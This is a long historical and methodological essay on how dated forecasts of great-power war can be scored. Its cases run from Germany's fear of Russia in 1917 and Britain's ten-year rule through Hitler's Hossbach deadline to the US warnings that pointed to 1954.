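# The track record of dated forecasts of great-power war

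## What a dated war forecast claims and how it can be scored

A dated forecast of great-power war gives a year or span of years for a possible war between major states. Intelligence services and military commanders make most of these forecasts. In its *Assessment of the threat from Russia*, dated 24 September 2026, the Danish Defence Intelligence Service described a "low but growing risk" that Russia would launch a limited attack on one or more NATO countries on its border, and called the coming years a window of opportunity for Moscow. It added that Russia could launch such an attack even if it had not yet built the forces for a regional war.

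### Four kinds of claim that carry a date

The Danish service forecast an action and separately described a capability. In public debate, people often confuse the two and apply the date given for one to the other.

An event date is a year or period by which a forecaster says a war or attack is likely to happen. Few forecasters give one. In August 2026 three people familiar with US intelligence told CNN that President Putin could try a limited attack on a NATO member within the next few years, according to CP24's *U.S. intel assesses Putin could launch attack aimed at testing NATO unity* (2026). Their scenarios ranged from a cyberattack to a small incursion, and they gave no probability. If several years pass without an attack, nobody will be able to show that the assessment was wrong.

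A readiness date is a year by which a forecaster says a state will be able to fight a given war, whether or not it chooses to. The Danish service made this distinction in February 2025. The Kyiv Independent article *Russia may find opportunity to launch large-scale war on Europe* quoted its view that Moscow had not decided to start a war with NATO but was building the capacity to make that choice.

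Other dates come from an order or goal that officials attribute to a leader. US officials say Xi Jinping told China's armed forces to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027. That is a claim about what Xi said, so it can be true even if the forces miss the target and China never invades.

A conditional timeline is a readiness or event date counted from when a stated condition is met. The Danish assessment of February 2025, for example, said that if the fighting in Ukraine stopped, Russia could fight a local war against one neighbour after about six months, threaten a regional war around the Baltic Sea after about two years, and be ready for a large-scale war in Europe after about five. European Pravda's *Russia could be ready for war with Europe in five years* (2025) mentioned the ceasefire condition in its text but not in its headline, so someone who read only the headline would record the forecast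 date as 2030. The war in Ukraine was still going on in September 2026, so none of these periods had begun.

| Kind of claim | Right if | Wrong if | Undecided if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event date | An attack of the named kind happens in the period | The period ends without one, and the forecaster had called it certain | The forecaster only said "could", or gave a probability that one case cannot test |
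| Readiness date | Forces, stocks and training reach the stated level by the date | They fall short of it | Outsiders cannot see the forces well enough, and no war tests them |
| Order or goal | Documents or witnesses show that the leader set it | They show that the leader did not, or set something else | The archives stay closed |
| Conditional timeline | The condition comes true and the rest follows on schedule | The condition comes true and the rest does not follow | The condition never comes true |

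Peace on the forecast date is evidence against a forecast of when war will start, but very little evidence about other kinds of dated forecast. An early war does not refute a forecast of when a country's forces will be ready, because governments sometimes attack before they are ready. The Danes raised this possibility in September 2026.

### How a forecast earns a score

A forecast's accuracy depends on both whether the event happened and whether the forecaster expressed a suitable degree of certainty about it, as Lehner, Michelson and Adelman explained in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (2010).

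Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Lehner and colleagues took 144 forecasts from ten documents, two of them US intelligence estimates, and had readers turn the wording into percentages. Readers put 34 of the forecasts at 80 percent, and 28 of those (82 percent) came true. The match was weaker at 60 percent, where 7 of 15 forecasts came true instead of the expected 9.

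Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without it. Suppose 5 in every 100 crises end in war. That 5 percent is the base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable periods. A forecaster who gives each of 100 such crises a 5 percent chance of war is calibrated but does not distinguish the five that end in war from the other 95.

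The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), and lower is better. In the invented example, the forecaster who always says 5 percent scores 0.0475. A second forecaster gives 50 percent to ten crises, including all five that end in war, and zero to the other ninety. That forecaster scores 0.025, and the whole improvement comes from discrimination.

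If a war does not happen, a forecaster who gave it an 80 percent chance scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, and one who gave it 10 percent scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. If it had happened, the scores would have been 0.04 and 0.81. Although the gap is large, a single outcome does not show whether either forecaster is well calibrated. When a calibrated forecaster says 80 percent, there should be no war one time in five, and this may have been one of those times, while the other forecaster may give 10 percent on every question.

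Additional cases make high probabilities of war much easier to check than low ones. If three separate wars fail to come after forecasts of 80 percent, that is strong evidence that the forecaster is poorly calibrated, because a calibrated one would see this result less than once in a hundred tries. Ten forecasts of 10 percent would be followed by no wars about 35 percent of the time if the 10 percent were right, and about 90 percent of the time if the true figure were 1 percent. Ten outcomes without war are therefore only weak evidence about which figure is right, although a defence ministry would plan very differently for each. These calculations also assume that the cases are independent, which repeated forecasts about the same two rivals are not.

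The last term is the horizon, the time between a forecast and the date it covers. A 20 percent chance of war within one year implies a much higher risk than a 20 percent chance within ten. Comparing them requires a yearly hazard, the probability that war happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The horizon also affects accuracy. *How Good Is Your Batting Average* (Marchio 2016) reports that reviews of US estimates from the 1950s found better accuracy at two to three years than at three to ten.

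### What "a fair chance" meant in 1961

A Brier score is calculated from numerical probabilities, but most war forecasts are put in words, which readers can misinterpret. The standard example is the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of CIA-backed Cuban exiles in April 1961. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to evaluate the plan. They privately put the odds of success at about 30 percent but told him in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, said they had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

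The Chiefs' forecast of a "fair" chance can be given a Brier score only after someone assigns it a probability. Because the operation failed, reading "fair" as 30 percent gives a penalty of 0.09, while reading it as 60 percent gives 0.36, four times as large.

In the *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Chiefs gave a "favorable assessment" of the chances of initial military success, but said ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. Kennedy's optimism therefore had some basis in the text, and the "fair chance" was partly a conditional forecast. The memorandum contains no percentage. Friedman and colleagues took the episode from a 1979 book by Peter Wyden, who described Gray as still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures.

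The Chiefs were also judging a different landing, near Trinidad. When the White House wanted something less spectacular, the Chiefs spent about an hour on the alternatives. They ranked the Bay of Pigs the best of the alternatives but still thought Trinidad more likely to succeed, according to testimony in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*. A witness who was asked whether anyone had told Kennedy of that preference at the 16 March meeting answered, "I don't think so." Vague wording was therefore one of several failures, though Gray thought it a serious one.

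Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are expressed in words instead of numbers. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 people had made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015, and rounded them into coarser groups to imitate ordinary intelligence language. The official list of probability words gives seven groups, "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence give three, and phrases such as "we assess" give two. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. However, the tournament's organisers had written each question precisely enough for a judge to settle it, and few war warnings are that precise.

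News outlets also reported the Danish assessment of September 2026 in two different ways within a day. Euronews' *Denmark says Russian invasion of NATO country 'highly unlikely'* (2026) and The News International's *Russia may test NATO with military attack in coming months* (2026) covered the same three pages. The headlines do not strictly conflict, because an invasion and a limited attack are different events, but they would have given readers opposite ideas of the danger. Either group of readers could later feel that events had proved the Danes right or wrong. Lehner and colleagues suspected that analysts reinterpret their own forecasts in this way, remembering "may occur" as "probable" if the event happens and "improbable" if it does not.

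### Why Abbot Smith gave up on a score

The CIA had tried to score its forecasts long before. Its Office of National Estimates produced National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), formal judgments agreed among US intelligence agencies, often about the future. Between 1955 and 1962 the agencies reviewed more than 200 estimates in what they called validity studies. These sorted judgments into valid, flawed and undecidable but, Marchio found, gave no percentages. Abbot Smith, Sherman Kent's deputy at the office, reviewed more than eighty estimates about the Soviet Union himself and reported in 1958 that the job had "proved in many respects to be impossible".

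Smith gave the reasons in 1969 in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, an article then classified as secret. He reckoned that the office had produced some 1,200 to 1,500 estimates since 1950. A full count would mean checking at least 25,000 separate judgments, most of them undisputed background remarks in subordinate clauses. Smith supposed, without measuring it, that 95 percent of them proved right. He wrote that this result would be worth no more than the batting average of a major league team against "a scrub outfit in a sandlot". Counting only the important judgments would be more informative, but someone would have to decide which ones are important, and the score would no longer be objective.

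Many of the remaining judgments could not be scored as right or wrong. For example, an estimate might describe how other countries would respond to a step that the United States then did not take. Officials had the same trouble later, when they kept a box score on political estimates for one year in the 1970s. According to Marchio, half of the forecast events never resolved, and many of the others happened "but not quite in the way described".

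Wording was another obstacle. By the office's convention, "possible" had no probability attached, while "probable" meant about 60 or 65 percent. Those figures come from the CIA's transcription of Smith's article. A machine-read scan has 80 or 85 percent instead, but the lower figures must be correct, because in both released versions Smith goes on to treat "probably" as about a 60 percent chance.

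The most important objection to scoring war forecasts is that a warning can change the outcome. Smith imagined an event that had a true 60 percent chance of happening, but that US policy prevented because of the estimate. Smith described the estimate as "100 percent right—or was it?" Marchio found possible real cases in the validity studies. A 1955 estimate predicted that Brazil would move further left, but the country took a moderate course, partly because Washington decided to send substantial economic aid. If a warning of war leads the threatened side to arm and this deters the attack, a Brier score still penalises the forecaster.

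The case Smith found saddest was the estimate of 19 September 1962 on Soviet missiles in Cuba. It never stated that the Soviets would "probably" not deploy them, but every reader came away with that impression, and the missiles were already on their way. Smith thought the drafters had wanted to convey that deployment was unlikely but so dangerous that the government should prepare for it. He supposed that even this clearer version would have counted as wrong. The Danish "low but growing risk" also pairs a low probability with a warning, and a scorer who treats every "unlikely" as a "no" would misjudge both.

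Smith made only one test, in response to Senator Thomas Dodd's complaint that the agencies kept underestimating Soviet arms. He listed the weapons he thought most important to foresee.

| Soviet weapon | Year of estimate | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet medium bomber | 1950 | In service in 1952 (1953 in the scan) | 1954 |
| Heavy bomber | 1951 | Expected, no year given | 1954 |
| Surface-to-air missile of Soviet design | 1953 | Possible by 1955 | First German-based type 1953; next type 1958 or early 1959 |
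| Intercontinental missile | 1954 | Ready for series production about 1963, at the earliest 1960 | Operational 1960 |
| Defence against ballistic missiles | 1959 | First capability 1963 to 1966 | Began operating 1968 |
| New missile submarine | 1965 | Its missile in service 1967 to 1968 | 1968 |
| Multiple independently guided warheads | 1965 | Probably attainable 1970 to 1975 | Still open in 1969 |

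Smith concluded that no important Soviet weapon had appeared in fifteen or twenty years without advance notice in an NIE, and that where the dates were wrong they were usually too early. His list supports the first conclusion better than the second. The dates for the medium bomber and the missile defence are plainly too early, but the submarine date is right. The intercontinental missile came three years before the main forecast, though exactly on the earliest date, and the verdict on the surface-to-air missile depends on whether the German-based type counts. Elsewhere in the article, Smith cited a March 1953 estimate that the Soviets could test a thermonuclear device by mid-1955. They tested one in August 1953. He also chose the list himself, to rebut a critic.

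Even so, these are the parts of a readiness date that outsiders can check, and Kent agreed that the office estimated such things better than less tangible ones. The record on decisions to use force was poorer. No NIE predicted the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the agencies prepared no joint estimate on either in the months just before them. A score based only on forecasts would therefore omit both invasions.

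Lehner and colleagues disagreed with Smith. They argued that because each case is hard to judge, experts will review their own work too favorably, and only measurement across many forecasts can correct for this. To handle vague wording, they had five people read each document and averaged the probabilities these readers inferred. Other experts, who had not seen the forecasts, then judged what had happened. Readers inferred probabilities between 70 and 85 percent from one statement, that outside powers were not likely to be a major driver of violence in Iraq. Of the two experts who assessed it, one judged it false and the other could not answer. Such doubts matter less across 144 forecasts, and David Mandel and Alan Barnes later scored a larger set of Canadian intelligence forecasts. But averaging doesn't help score a forecast whose condition never comes true, or a warning that itself prevented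 the war. There have also been far too few great-power wars to estimate even one point on a calibration curve.

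## Before 1945: Russia in 1917, Britain's ten-year rule and Germany in 1939

Abbot Smith worried about forecasts that lead a government to prevent the event they predict. Readiness dates can have the opposite effect, because leaders who expect a rival to be too strong by a certain year have a reason to fight before then. Historians have argued for a century over how far this happened in Germany in 1914.

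### Germany's fear of Russia in 1917

The German General Staff, which planned the country's wars, had to prepare to fight France and Russia at once. In December 1905 its chief, Alfred von Schlieffen, proposed attacking France through Belgium and the Netherlands, destroying the French army about forty days after mobilisation, and then turning east. This could work only if Russia took a long time to assemble its troops. Russia was very weak in 1905, after a defeat by Japan and a revolution, but by about 1910 German intelligence had evidence that it could mobilise faster. According to Oliver Stein's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, published by 1914-1918-online, the General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Russia would be too strong for Germany to have any prospect of victory.

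Germany's calculation about 1917 rested partly on good evidence. A large Russian army programme adopted in 1914 was due to finish that year, and Russia was using French loans to build railways that would bring troops to the German border sooner. But the calculation concerned only what Russia would be able to do. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a debate about the German decision for war, Stephen Schuker pointed out that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army and railways.

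The date also depended on Germany's own choices. In the 1890s Germany had 50 percent more people than France but a smaller standing army, and from 1898 the navy took much of the military budget. A forecast that Russia would pull ahead by 1917 therefore depended on an assumption about how much Germany would spend in the meantime. The government responded with army laws in 1912 and 1913 that greatly enlarged the force. In 1913 Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, also cancelled the plan for a main deployment in the east. After that, Germany could not fight Russia without attacking France first.

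Moltke also argued for a preventive war, one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. On 8 December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II summoned his military chiefs after hearing that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it. In the diary entry published as *The "War Council"*, Admiral Müller (1912) recorded Moltke as saying: "I consider a war inevitable—the sooner, the better." Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the naval building programme, wanted to wait a year and a half. Moltke answered that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster. Müller thought the meeting had "almost no results" and noted that Moltke had not gone on to propose an ultimatum to Russia or France.

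By 1914 Moltke was more specific, telling Gottlieb von Jagow, the head of the Foreign Office, that Germany's enemies would complete their armaments in two or three years, which meant 1916 or 1917. He saw "no alternative to waging a preventive war" while Germany could still more or less hold its own. Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war* quotes the passage. Ferguson found the same argument in a conversation between the Kaiser and the banker Max Warburg on 21 June 1914, a week before the assassination at Sarajevo, and traced it through the diplomatic documents to the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg.

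It is much harder to show that this belief caused the war. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders had decided on war at the 1912 meeting and then waited for an occasion. Marc Trachtenberg wrote in the 2017 debate that virtually all historians have given up this claim. Fischer said in 1988 that he had never made it, though it is plainly in his book.

Trachtenberg also corrected Fischer's reading of a letter that Jagow sent to the ambassador in London on 18 July 1914. Fischer presented it as a case for fighting Russia before it was ready. Jagow did write that Russia was not ready to fight but would be in a few years. But he concluded that Russia would therefore want to stay out, which made a local war between Austria and Serbia fairly safe. Moltke had used the same forecast to argue for a European war. Jagow was wrong, and the belief that Russia was unready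 may have done as much harm in July 1914 as the fear of its future strength.

The historians in that debate still disagree about what Germany wanted. Dale Copeland thinks its leaders preferred a continental war to a local one because this was perhaps their last good chance against Russia. Trachtenberg accepts that Germany fought for preventive reasons but finds similar thinking in Paris and St Petersburg. Snyder's *Better Now Than Later* (2014) likewise starts from the puzzle that every continental great power saw 1914 as a favourable year for war. If Germany's position was getting worse relative to Russia's, Russia should have wanted to wait, so at least one side had probably misjudged. Copeland and Schuker reject the comparison with France and Russia. Copeland argues that those two countries mobilised because they thought war was days away, and Schuker argues that preventive thinking in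 both was largely confined to soldiers with little power.

There is wider agreement that the land arms race helped bring on the war. 1914-1918-online's *Arms race prior to 1914 armament policy* reaches this conclusion, as do several earlier studies, though it treats armaments as one factor among many. The German army had also convinced itself that it was a good time for war. According to Lambi's *Epilogue*, it judged in 1914 that the Russian army lacked confidence, that a change in the length of military service had weakened French training, and that German howitzers were better than Russia's or France's.

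This evidence does not show that German leaders expected an easy victory. In *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke (1914) pressed the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, on 29 July to move against Russia and treated a two-front war as inevitable, but also warned of a war that would "annihilate for decades the civilisation of almost all Europe". On 30 July, Bethmann Hollweg told Prussian ministers that control had been lost. The 1917 date probably made both men more willing to risk a war. The evidence that they set out to start one because of it is weaker, and Copeland's case depends largely on how one ranks the outcomes they preferred.

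Nobody can now score the forecast itself. Russia's army was collapsing by the end of 1917, but only after three years of war, so its condition then shows little about what it would have been after three more years of peace. Germany defeated Russia while also fighting France and Britain, which suggests that the General Staff had overrated the Russians, but the army Germany defeated had not completed its programme.

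The General Staff's earlier advice is a better test. The elder Moltke called for preventive war in 1875 and 1887, and Schlieffen did so in 1905, but the politicians refused each time. Germany had decades of peace with its neighbours after the first two refusals, so waiting was not fatal. The 1905 case is less clear, because Russia was much weaker then than it would be in 1914. Schlieffen was right that the military odds would get worse, but he had not shown that Germany would have to fight at all.

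### Ten years of peace, counted from today

Britain's best-known dated judgment between the wars was a forecast of peace. In August 1919 David Lloyd George's cabinet told the armed services to draw up their spending requests on the assumption that the Empire would "not be engaged in any great war during the next ten years" (quoted in International School History's *The Ten Year Rule*). Ministers attached no probability to this assumption, and it served mainly to hold down budgets.

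Britain's government instructed the armed services to assume that there would be no great war for ten years, counted at first from 1919. The war secretary confirmed the instruction to Parliament in 1922, according to Hansard, the official record. In 1923 a member asked whether the services were still to assume this "for 10 years from 1919", and the prime minister said they were (Hansard 1923). By then about six and a half of the ten years remained. The instruction also provided for the possible expansion of trained units in an emergency (Hansard 1924).

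In 1928 Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, persuaded his colleagues to change the rule so that the ten years began again each day. Until the government formally cancelled the rule, the services had to assume on any given day that no great war would come for ten years, so the assumed period of peace never got shorter. International School History describes an annual renewal, but the 1928 decision made it daily.

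Britain declared war on Germany on 3 September 1939, so it is possible to work out when the assumption stopped being true.

| Assumption made | Ten years end | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|
| August 1919 | August 1929 | Yes |
| July 1928, when the rule began to roll | July 1938 | Yes |
| Early September 1929 | Early September 1939 | No, by days |
| March 1932, when the government cancelled it | March 1942 | No, by two and a half years |

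The fixed forecast of 1919 was therefore correct. The rolling version lasted about 44 months and was right for roughly the first 14 and wrong for the last 30.

The ten-year rule, Britain's assumption that no great war would come within the next ten years, became false in September 1929, but nobody could have seen this at the time. Hitler's party then held 12 seats in the German parliament, and he did not take office until January 1933. A ten-year forecast takes up to ten years to check, and by then the forecaster has issued many more. A rolling assumption of peace is also certain to fail if a great war ever comes. If Britain had kept the rule until war broke out, it would have been false throughout the preceding decade, when the country most needed to prepare.

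A rule that assumes ten years of peace is risky even when the chance of war in any one year is low. If the yearly chance of a great-power war is 3 percent, the chance of ten years without one is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74 percent. An official who assumes ten years of peace will therefore be wrong about one time in four, and a defence budget built on that assumption makes no allowance for the risk.

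The government gave up the rule in March 1932 because of Japan. After Japan attacked Manchuria and Shanghai, the Chiefs of Staff, who headed the three services, made a final protest about the state of the forces. They were right about the danger, because Japan attacked British territory in December 1941, a few months before the ten years were up. But war with Germany, which had hardly figured in the decision, had already proved the assumption wrong.

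The rule's harm is less clear than its reputation suggests. International School History says the rule justified immediate cuts, and that military spending fell from £692 million in 1919–20 to £115 million in 1921–22. Much of that fall must have come from sending a wartime army home. The historian John Ferris showed in the 1980s that the rule had little influence on the services' policies before 1924, and that the Treasury lacked the almost unlimited power over the services that earlier writers had supposed. The rule did increase the Treasury's power from about 1925.

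Gibbs's *Grand Strategy*, the official British history of rearmament, gives several reasons why the services still had not completed their 1920s programmes by 1933, including the ten-year rule, the hopeful foreign policy that had made the rule acceptable, and a shortage of money that the Depression made worse. Cancelling the rule changed little at first, and spending did not rise until 1934–35.

Lloyd George still believed in the ten-year figure in August 1934, when he personally guaranteed readers of a French newspaper ten more years without a major war, according to the Evening Post's *Not for Ten Years* (1934). He accepted that the psychological conditions for war existed but thought people should also consider the material facts. He made this event forecast with complete certainty, and it was wrong by five years. British officials had reached a different view of Germany six months before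 his guarantee.

### The committee of 1934 and the year 1939

In November 1933 the British government set up the Defence Requirements Committee to find out what its forces lacked. The committee reported in February 1934, thirteen months after Hitler took power, and named Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy" against which Britain should make its long-term plans. Later that year the cabinet agreed to fix the worst deficiencies over about five years, which meant finishing around 1939.

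The officials showed foresight in naming Germany. Japan was the more obvious threat at the time, but Germany, then still weak, later proved the greater danger to Britain itself. Many British people still thought the peace treaty had wronged Germany, and Gibbs found that they were slow to accept that Hitler wanted more than to revise the treaty.

The choice of year may not have been a forecast. Gibbs describes the committee's first task as completing plans that the services had drawn up in the 1920s, such as an air force of 52 squadrons. Five years is a convenient length for such a programme, and his account of it does not rely on a prediction that Germany would attack in the fifth year. In July 1935 the cabinet's advisers received a broader instruction to propose programmes that would bring each service to the widest necessary readiness by the end of the financial year 1938–39, but "within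 the limits of practicability". That financial year ended on 31 March 1939, five months before the war.

This was a readiness date that Britain set for its own forces. It rested on judgments about the danger and about what the country could afford and build, and ministers could have moved it for either reason. The committee submitted its new recommendations in November 1935, and the government turned them into policy early in 1936.

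Military planners then used 1939 as the year of a possible war. The Chiefs of Staff Sub-Committee reported on how Britain could best use its strength in a war "arising from German aggression in 1939". Its starting point, which it called arbitrary, was that Britain, France and Belgium would probably be fighting Germany in the first stage. When the war came, Germany attacked Poland first, and Belgium stayed neutral until the Germans invaded it in May 1940. The planners got the year in the title right but misjudged how the war would open, as one would expect if they had picked a year in order to have something definite to plan for.

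It took luck for the target date to match the year war began. Britain and Germany came close to war over Czechoslovakia in September 1938. If the Munich conference had failed, war would have begun six months before the target date, and people might now cite the programme as an example of complacency. The choice of 1939 was still sensible, and it was reasonable to fear a war some years after 1934.

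Britain predicted the right year for war but still lacked the forces it needed. Gibbs judges that the 1934 programmes were out of date from the start, because they completed plans made for a safer decade. Until early 1939 ministers also avoided preparing the army for a major campaign on the Continent, the kind of war they least wanted. British planners foresaw the first months in north-western Europe fairly well, but their plans were irrelevant to the German conquest of western Europe in 1940 and to Japan's advance through South-East Asia.

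### Hitler's own date

The year looks even luckier given what Hitler told his commanders on 5 November 1937. *Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* (Hossbach, 1937), which his military adjutant wrote five days later, records him saying that he would solve Germany's "problem of space" by force, and "at the latest by 1943–45". He expected Germany's position to worsen after that, as its weapons became obsolete, its reserves ran short and other countries finished rearming. He also feared a food crisis, and mentioned that he and the other Nazi leaders were growing older.

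This was close to Moltke's reasoning in 1914, except that Moltke's concerned Russia rather than the whole of Europe. Unlike Moltke, who could only advise, Hitler would give the order to go to war himself.

Hitler also said he would move sooner if a domestic crisis tied up the French army or if France went to war with another state, probably Italy. In either case Germany would attack Czechoslovakia, and if France was at war it might do so as early as 1938. He thought Britain had almost certainly written off the Czechs already, and that France probably had too. His war minister, Werner von Blomberg, and the army's commander, Werner von Fritsch, repeatedly warned that Germany must not have Britain and France as enemies.

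Neither condition came true, but Hitler moved anyway. He annexed Austria in March 1938, took the Czech borderlands that autumn and occupied Prague in March 1939. His guess about British and French attitudes to the Czechs proved right at Munich. But when he attacked Poland, Britain and France went to war with him, more than three years before 1943. He had technically kept to his deadline, since he had said "at the latest", but the period he gave was badly wrong as a guide to when a general war would start, even though he started it himself.

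Historians disagree about how seriously Hitler meant any of it. Wright and Stafford, in *A Blueprint for World War?*, found that the commanders had asked for the meeting because rearmament was falling rapidly behind its targets for lack of steel. That gave Hitler a motive to impress them with the urgency of his aims. According to History Learning's *The Hossbach Memorandum*, Timothy Mason doubted that Hitler had a master plan for war, and A. J. P. Taylor thought the document misleading, partly because of how American lawyers edited it for the Nuremberg trials. These doubts weaken the memorandum as proof of a fixed timetable, but they do less to weaken the point about forecasting, because a leader who names a year to win an argument over steel is also a poor source for the date of a war.

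Because of the steel shortage, Germany was falling behind its own programme in 1937, so an analyst who had counted its weapons and factories perfectly would have had reason to move the readiness date back. But Hitler went to war before his forces had reached the strength he wanted. If British intelligence had obtained Hossbach's full text that winter, it would have found a possible attack on the Czechs in 1938 and a final deadline of 1943 to 1945, but nothing about a war over Poland in 1939.

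## American, British and Canadian warnings of war with the Soviet Union by 1954

American intelligence after 1945 had nothing from Moscow like Hossbach's record of Hitler. The CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb*, finished in April 1950, admitted that analysts had no factual information on any decision or plan of the Politburo, the small committee that ran the Soviet Union. But analysts could try to count Soviet atomic bombs, and the best-known warning date of the early Cold War, 1954, came from that count.

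### How a bomb count became a year

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. From October the CIA tried to agree with the other intelligence agencies on how the bomb affected the chance of war. It failed, and in April 1950 it published its own view, ORE 91-49, with four dissents. The first two columns below give its estimate of the Soviet stockpile. The third shows how many bombs would reach their targets if 40 percent of the low figure or 60 percent of the high figure got through.

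| Date | Estimated Soviet bombs | Bombs on target |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1950 | 10–20 | 4–12 |
| Mid-1951 | 25–45 | 10–27 |
| Mid-1952 | 45–90 | 18–54 |
| Mid-1953 | 70–135 | 28–81 |
| Mid-1954 | 120–200 | 48–120 |

The estimate in the last row was the weakest. The analysts wrote that nobody could make a well-founded estimate beyond 1953, but they suggested 120 to 200 bombs "for planning purposes", on the basis that Soviet plant capacity might grow by about half after 1952.

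The US armed services estimated that 10 to 50 bombs on target would hamper mobilisation and cause more than a million casualties. Between 50 and 125 would prevent the United States from launching an immediate atomic counter-offensive. Up to 200 would cause more than ten million casualties and might leave the country unable to wage offensive war.

That same month Paul Nitze of the State Department and his colleagues combined the two estimates in NSC-68, a policy review for President Truman. According to *Nitze's “Bludgeon”* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, they assumed that 40 to 60 percent of Soviet bombs would reach their targets. A stockpile of 200 would then put about 100 bombs on the United States, so they called the day Moscow would have 200 "a critical date". Their stockpile table, reproduced in the National Security Council's *Excerpts from NSC-68*, gives ranges up to mid-1953 and a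 single figure of 200 for mid-1954.

The CIA had written that the Soviets would probably have 200 bombs some time between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. Nitze's group used only the earliest date, so its estimate for 1954, the year that mattered most, had no range. If the Soviets had only 120 bombs by mid-1954, between 48 and 72 would have reached their targets.

The estimate of the Soviet stockpile in 1950 was also wrong. Raymond Garthoff notes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the CIA credited the Soviets with 25 usable bombs in August 1950, when they had no stockpile of ready weapons. He calls the figure of 200 for 1954 "somewhat inflated".

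The 1954 date was a conditional estimate of when the Soviet Union could be ready for war. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council paper drafted by Nitze's group, said that the Soviets could seriously damage vital American centres within four years if they achieved surprise and if American defences grew no faster than planned. It added that the Kremlin "might be tempted to strike swiftly and with stealth" once it thought it could cancel out America's atomic superiority. The paper gave no probability of such an attack.

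### The CIA's reversal in June 1950

The CIA had considered in April whether such a stockpile would lead Moscow to attack, and concluded that it would not necessarily do so. Its analysts held that Soviet leaders expected capitalism to collapse and preferred subversion to war with a stronger United States. They accepted that the bomb added to the danger, because a chance to knock the United States out quickly would be tempting. But they thought Soviet leaders would probably first want to be virtually certain of surprise and of preventing retaliation, and would also want a better bomber than the Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29.

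The State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force all dissented from the paper, for different reasons. The Army thought it minimised the threat and wanted it withdrawn. Air Force intelligence believed that the Kremlin had held back only because it was weaker, and wrote that "we are at war right now".

The State Department's objection was about the burden of proof. Its analysts had no evidence that Moscow was planning an attack, but they did not think this showed that it wasn't. Before the Soviet bomb, the usual view was that an attack was unlikely because the United States was so much stronger. The analysts thought this view needed re-examining, so they asked whether there was evidence that the Soviets would *not* attack. They were right to re-examine it, but so little was known about the Politburo that no estimate could have supplied that evidence.

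On 9 June 1950 the CIA issued a revised estimate, ORE 32-50, that the other agencies could accept. Garthoff writes that the CIA abandoned its earlier judgment under pressure. North Korea invaded the South sixteen days later, so the invasion cannot explain the change.

Nitze's group had used the CIA's bomb count but ignored its view of Soviet intentions. They were also writing to persuade. Secretary of State Dean Acheson later recalled that NSC-68 was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. Truman wanted to hold down military spending and responded by asking what the programme would cost. The Korean War led him to raise spending. He had proposed $13 billion for defence in the 1951 financial year, and the Council on Foreign Relations puts actual spending at $58 billion. *America's Cold Warrior*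 describes a tripling of the defence budget.

### From "grave danger" to "unlikely"

The invasion also changed the agencies' short-term forecasts. In August 1950 CIA analysts wrote that Soviet readiness suggested Moscow might feel justified in running a substantial risk of war during the rest of that year. On 15 November the agencies issued NIE-3, the first CIA-drafted National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet capabilities and intentions. They warned that Soviet rulers might deliberately provoke a general war when they thought their relative strength was greatest. The agencies expected that period to run "from now through 1954" and to peak about 1952. They also raised the expected stockpile for mid-1954 to 245 bombs. However, they said they could not determine from intelligence when Moscow would decide on war.

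NSC-68 and the later NIE-3 both singled out 1954, but for different reasons. NSC-68 predicted that the danger would grow until that year, when the Soviets would have enough bombs. NIE-3 held that the danger had already begun and would ease after 1954.

A month later Chinese troops were fighting the Americans in Korea. In NIE-15, dated 11 December, the agencies wrote that "the possibility cannot be disregarded" that the Soviet Union had already decided on general war. This statement cannot be scored because it gives no date or probability. The CIA's *IAC minutes 11 Dec 1950* (1950) record that agency representatives approved the draft in principle so that General Walter Bedell Smith, the CIA's director, could use it at the National Security Council that afternoon, and that they planned to issue it as a preliminary estimate.

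The warnings continued through 1951. The CIA's *Probable Developments in the World Situation Through Mid-1953* called the period up to the middle of 1953 "one of acute danger of global war". The director of naval intelligence had dissented from another estimate that August, saying that the Soviet Union was unlikely to start a war deliberately in 1952.

Five months later all the agencies adopted that view in NIE-48, *Likelihood of the Deliberate Initiation of Full-Scale War by the USSR*, which the Office of the Historian has published. They reasoned that a general war would bring certain destruction to the Soviet Union and might end the Soviet system, while Moscow still had chances to gain ground by other means, especially in Asia. But they thought the Kremlin would almost certainly strike first if it believed that a Western attack was imminent and that striking first would improve its chances,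 and would probably also do so if it saw the military balance turning irreversibly against it. They still saw a "grave danger" that a smaller Soviet move would lead to an unplanned general war.

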